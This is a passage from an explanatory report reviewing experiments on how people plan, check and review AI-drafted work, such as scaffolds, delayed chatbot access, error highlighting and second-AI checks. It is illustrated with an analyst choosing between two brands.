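*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* describes a test of software with added panels that made people plan a document before the AI drafted it. These panels were the scaffolds for metacognition, which means thinking about one's own thinking.

In the experiment, 297 American adults each wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work at a client. For the first brief, 153 used the panels to specify their message, reader and aim, and then to choose from suggested analytical approaches, structures and issues to consider. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window.

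People with the panels averaged 27.8 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16.4 for the others. GPT-5.4 scored their briefs 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters, who read a sample of 107 briefs, found a larger advantage of 0.44 points. But they saw the original formatting, and briefs written with the panels had more headings. People with the panels also reported a higher mental load and rated the AI as less helpful.

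Some of the benefit lasted into the second brief, when nobody had the panels and both groups took about 11 minutes. The people who had used the panels earlier gave the AI clearer instructions and still scored slightly higher. In a survey three days later, 65% of them remembered the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, but only about half of the participants responded.

Planning didn't become a habit for everyone. On the second brief, 37% of the people who had just used the panels copied much of the task's wording into the chat as their prompt, as did 44% of the others. They did this even though the best briefs would earn a bonus.

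The researchers didn't measure whether anyone caught a mistake. The AI generated the panels' options from each person's request, so the panels could also have passed on the AI's framing. If the North analyst had typed "Which brand should get the money?", the panel might have listed one-off orders among the issues to consider, or it might have listed market share and brand awareness instead. In the second case, she would have planned carefully around the wrong question and later remembered the planning as her own.

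### Working alone first

A simpler way to protect her framing is to keep the AI out of the first part of the task. The scaffold researchers cite an experiment on this, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), in which 393 people played city councillors. A company had caused water contamination and offered to deal with it if the city dropped its lawsuits, and the participants had to decide whether to accept.

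Participants had seven documents, some more relevant and trustworthy than others, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. Depending on the condition, they could use a GPT-4o chatbot with access to the documents for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

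| When the chatbot was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who had to wait for it. With 30 minutes, those who had to wait did better, but none of the differences between the 30-minute groups was statistically significant on its own. The effect of timing clearly depended on how long people had. The scaffold researchers overstate the study's findings by citing it as evidence that waiting improves overall quality when people have enough time.

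Waiting more clearly improved balance. Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their arguments were less one-sided. Some had argued only against the offer until the chatbot gave them points in the offer's favour.

Having the chatbot throughout seems to have made people less careful about evidence. Given 30 minutes, people who had it throughout judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents correctly, compared with 44% for people without it. People who started alone consulted many more documents while writing when they had 30 minutes instead of 10, but those who started with the chatbot consulted barely more. If the analyst behaves the same way, starting with the AI will make her less likely to go back to the interviews, even when she has time.

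Zhi and colleagues tested the chatbot and found no case in which it misrepresented a document, so the experiment can't show whether people who start alone are better at catching an AI's mistakes. It does suggest that starting alone is a poor idea when time is short.

### Drawing attention to weak points

The consulting firm Accenture tried a more direct approach in an experiment with MIT. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that 140 of the firm's research professionals wrote two executive summaries from ChatGPT's output. One group saw highlighting on correct passages, possible errors and omissions. A second group saw it only on possible errors and omissions, and the rest saw no highlighting.

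People with full highlighting found more errors and omissions but took longer. Chakraborty thinks the lighter version best balanced accuracy and speed, but he gives no figures for either effect. He is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and the article appeared in Fortune, which Accenture sponsors.

The highlighting was meant to come from a hypothetical tool. A real tool would have to find the errors and omissions first, and an AI that could detect that the $9m order was missing from the memo could add it. Chakraborty also reports that the three groups gave similar answers when asked if they had become more aware of the errors to look for. This shows only that the highlighting didn't change how aware they felt, though he takes it as a sign that they still overestimated their ability to spot errors.

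In later work, people looked for the weaknesses themselves. For *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a meeting. For each task, participants saw the AI's step-by-step plan and its draft. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

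Participants first judged whether the work was ready. Before they judged it again, one group chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption the AI might have made. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

Naming an assumption reduced overreliance on the AI the most and didn't increase mental load, but participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Doing both was not clearly better than only naming an assumption and may have been worse, so adding questions to a review form won't necessarily improve it.

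Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant support for a step the analyst could take before signing. Her memo assumes that North's growth will continue, and she might have noticed that if she had been required to name an assumption. But the participants could pick an assumption from a list, and she would have to think of one herself. A company that tried this should also count how many sound memos its reviewers reject.

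Slowing people down isn't enough by itself. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six obstacles added to a chatbot with 24 participants. All six made participants feel more ownership of their writing and take longer over it, but the study didn't measure accuracy. An analyst who feels more ownership of a memo may be more willing to sign it without being any more likely to catch its errors.

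### Checking one AI with another

If people check slowly and reluctantly, a company might ask a second AI to review the first one's memo. This is cheap, but how much it helps depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AIs each choose the wrong brand in 10 of 100 cases. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in one case, both are right in 81, and they disagree in 18. When they agree, they are right 99% of the time (81/82). Now suppose that eight of the ten mistakes are the same, because both AIs tend to overlook remarks in interviews. Then both are wrong in eight cases, both are right in 88, and they disagree in four. When they agree, they are right 92% of the time (88/96), hardly better than the 90% for one AI alone. An analyst who sees only that the AIs agree can't tell whether their mistakes are independent or shared.

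What the second AI receives is one reason why mistakes overlap.

| What the second AI receives | What it could find in the North case |
|---|---|
| The memo | Gaps in the argument, including the unstated assumption that growth will last |
| The memo and the sales table | Also any mistakes in the sums, of which there are none |
| The memo and the whole folder | The $9m order, if it looks beyond the evidence the memo uses |
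| The question and the whole folder, without the memo | The $9m order, and perhaps a better way to frame the question |

In the first two rows, the second AI has only the evidence the first one chose. It could ask whether any of North's sales were one-off, but it couldn't find out. In the third row it can find out, although the memo may lead it to compare growth rates in reported sales instead. It starts without the first AI's framing only in the last row, and even there the analyst's question may influence both systems in the same way.

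Using a different company's model to check the work doesn't guarantee an independent check. Language models learn from many of the same texts and may tend to recommend the same fashionable strategies. In the SIRIS tests, models from three companies sometimes kept the same bad recommendations, although GPT-6 Astra almost never did. A more capable checker can therefore be useful even if it isn't fully independent, but it would still need the right files.

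Disagreement between the two AIs may be the most useful result. If one recommends North and the other South, the analyst has a reason to find out why, which could lead her to the order. Someone has to read the interview and decide whether the $9m will recur, rather than asking which AI is more confident or bringing in a third to vote.

### A review sequence for North and South

The analyst could combine several of these ideas in a review before she signs. Its five steps have very different levels of support.

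1. Before asking the AI, she writes a provisional answer and her reasons. From the sales table alone she might write "North, because it is growing faster". Zhi and colleagues' results give this step some indirect support when she has enough time. But deciding first didn't fully protect participants in the hiring experiment.
2. She lists what would reverse her answer. She knows that North is ahead only if its growth will continue, so she writes, "South, if more than $7.5m of North's sales won't recur." This step has the best experimental support, because naming assumptions reduced overreliance in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. The causal training also made students write down more conditions of this kind, but it didn't test whether they used them to find mistakes.
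3. She opens the files that the AI didn't use. Here she reads the sales manager's interview and learns about the $9m order. This step is reasonable but untested, and it is the only one that gives her the missing fact.
4. She recomputes the figure that decides the matter, using what she has found. Without the order, North's growth falls to 2%, so South is ahead. This step is reasonable but untested too. It has to come after the third step, or she would only repeat her original check.
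5. She records who supplied each part. She might write: "I chose growth as the criterion. The AI chose the sales table. I found the one-off order and recalculated North's growth." The experiment on memory for AI's ideas gives her a good reason to write this down the same day, but nobody has shown that such a record helps people catch errors.

No experiment has tested the whole sequence, so it may work less well than its parts suggest. Two people could also get different results from it. An analyst who has never seen a one-off order distort a growth rate might list "a recession" as what would reverse her answer, then look for the wrong evidence in the interviews.

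The order of the steps could matter too. If she asks the AI for the list in the second step before making her own, she may get a longer and better list, but she may also limit herself to the AI's idea of what could go wrong. She could write her own first and then ask the AI what she missed, which would give her some of the benefit that people in Zhi and colleagues' experiment got from using the chatbot late.

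### When checking is worth the time

Suppose an hour-long review costs the company $100, 2 memos in 100 give the wrong advice, and the review catches half of those. The company then spends $10,000 on reviews for every error it catches. If acting on a wrong memo would cost $400,000, as it might with a large investment in the wrong brand, each review is worth $4,000 on average (0.02 × 0.5 × $400,000). For a memo about which printer to lease, where a mistake would cost $2,000, the review is worth $20.

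The value of review can depend on how the company handles false alarms. Suppose reviewers also question 5 of the 98 sound memos. If someone spends another hour with the files for each one, the company loses only $500. If the company instead reverses its decision whenever a reviewer is uneasy, it spoils five good decisions to prevent one bad one, which could easily cost more than having no review. When a reviewer objects, someone should therefore check the evidence before the company changes its decision. The analyst can justify overturning the North memo because she has an interview and a growth rate of 2%. Her discomfort with the memo would not be enough.

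These numbers are invented, and most companies don't know how often their AI-assisted memos are wrong or how many errors a review would catch. They could ask experienced staff to redo a random sample of recommendations from the original files, without seeing the memos. This would be expensive, but it would reveal errors nobody had suspected and show whether a cheaper review was catching them.

For everyday memos, the director could ask for two extra lines: what would reverse the advice, and which files nobody has read. On the North memo, she would have learned about the interviews from the second line. An AI could also write those lines, so she would sometimes have to ask the analyst about them in person.
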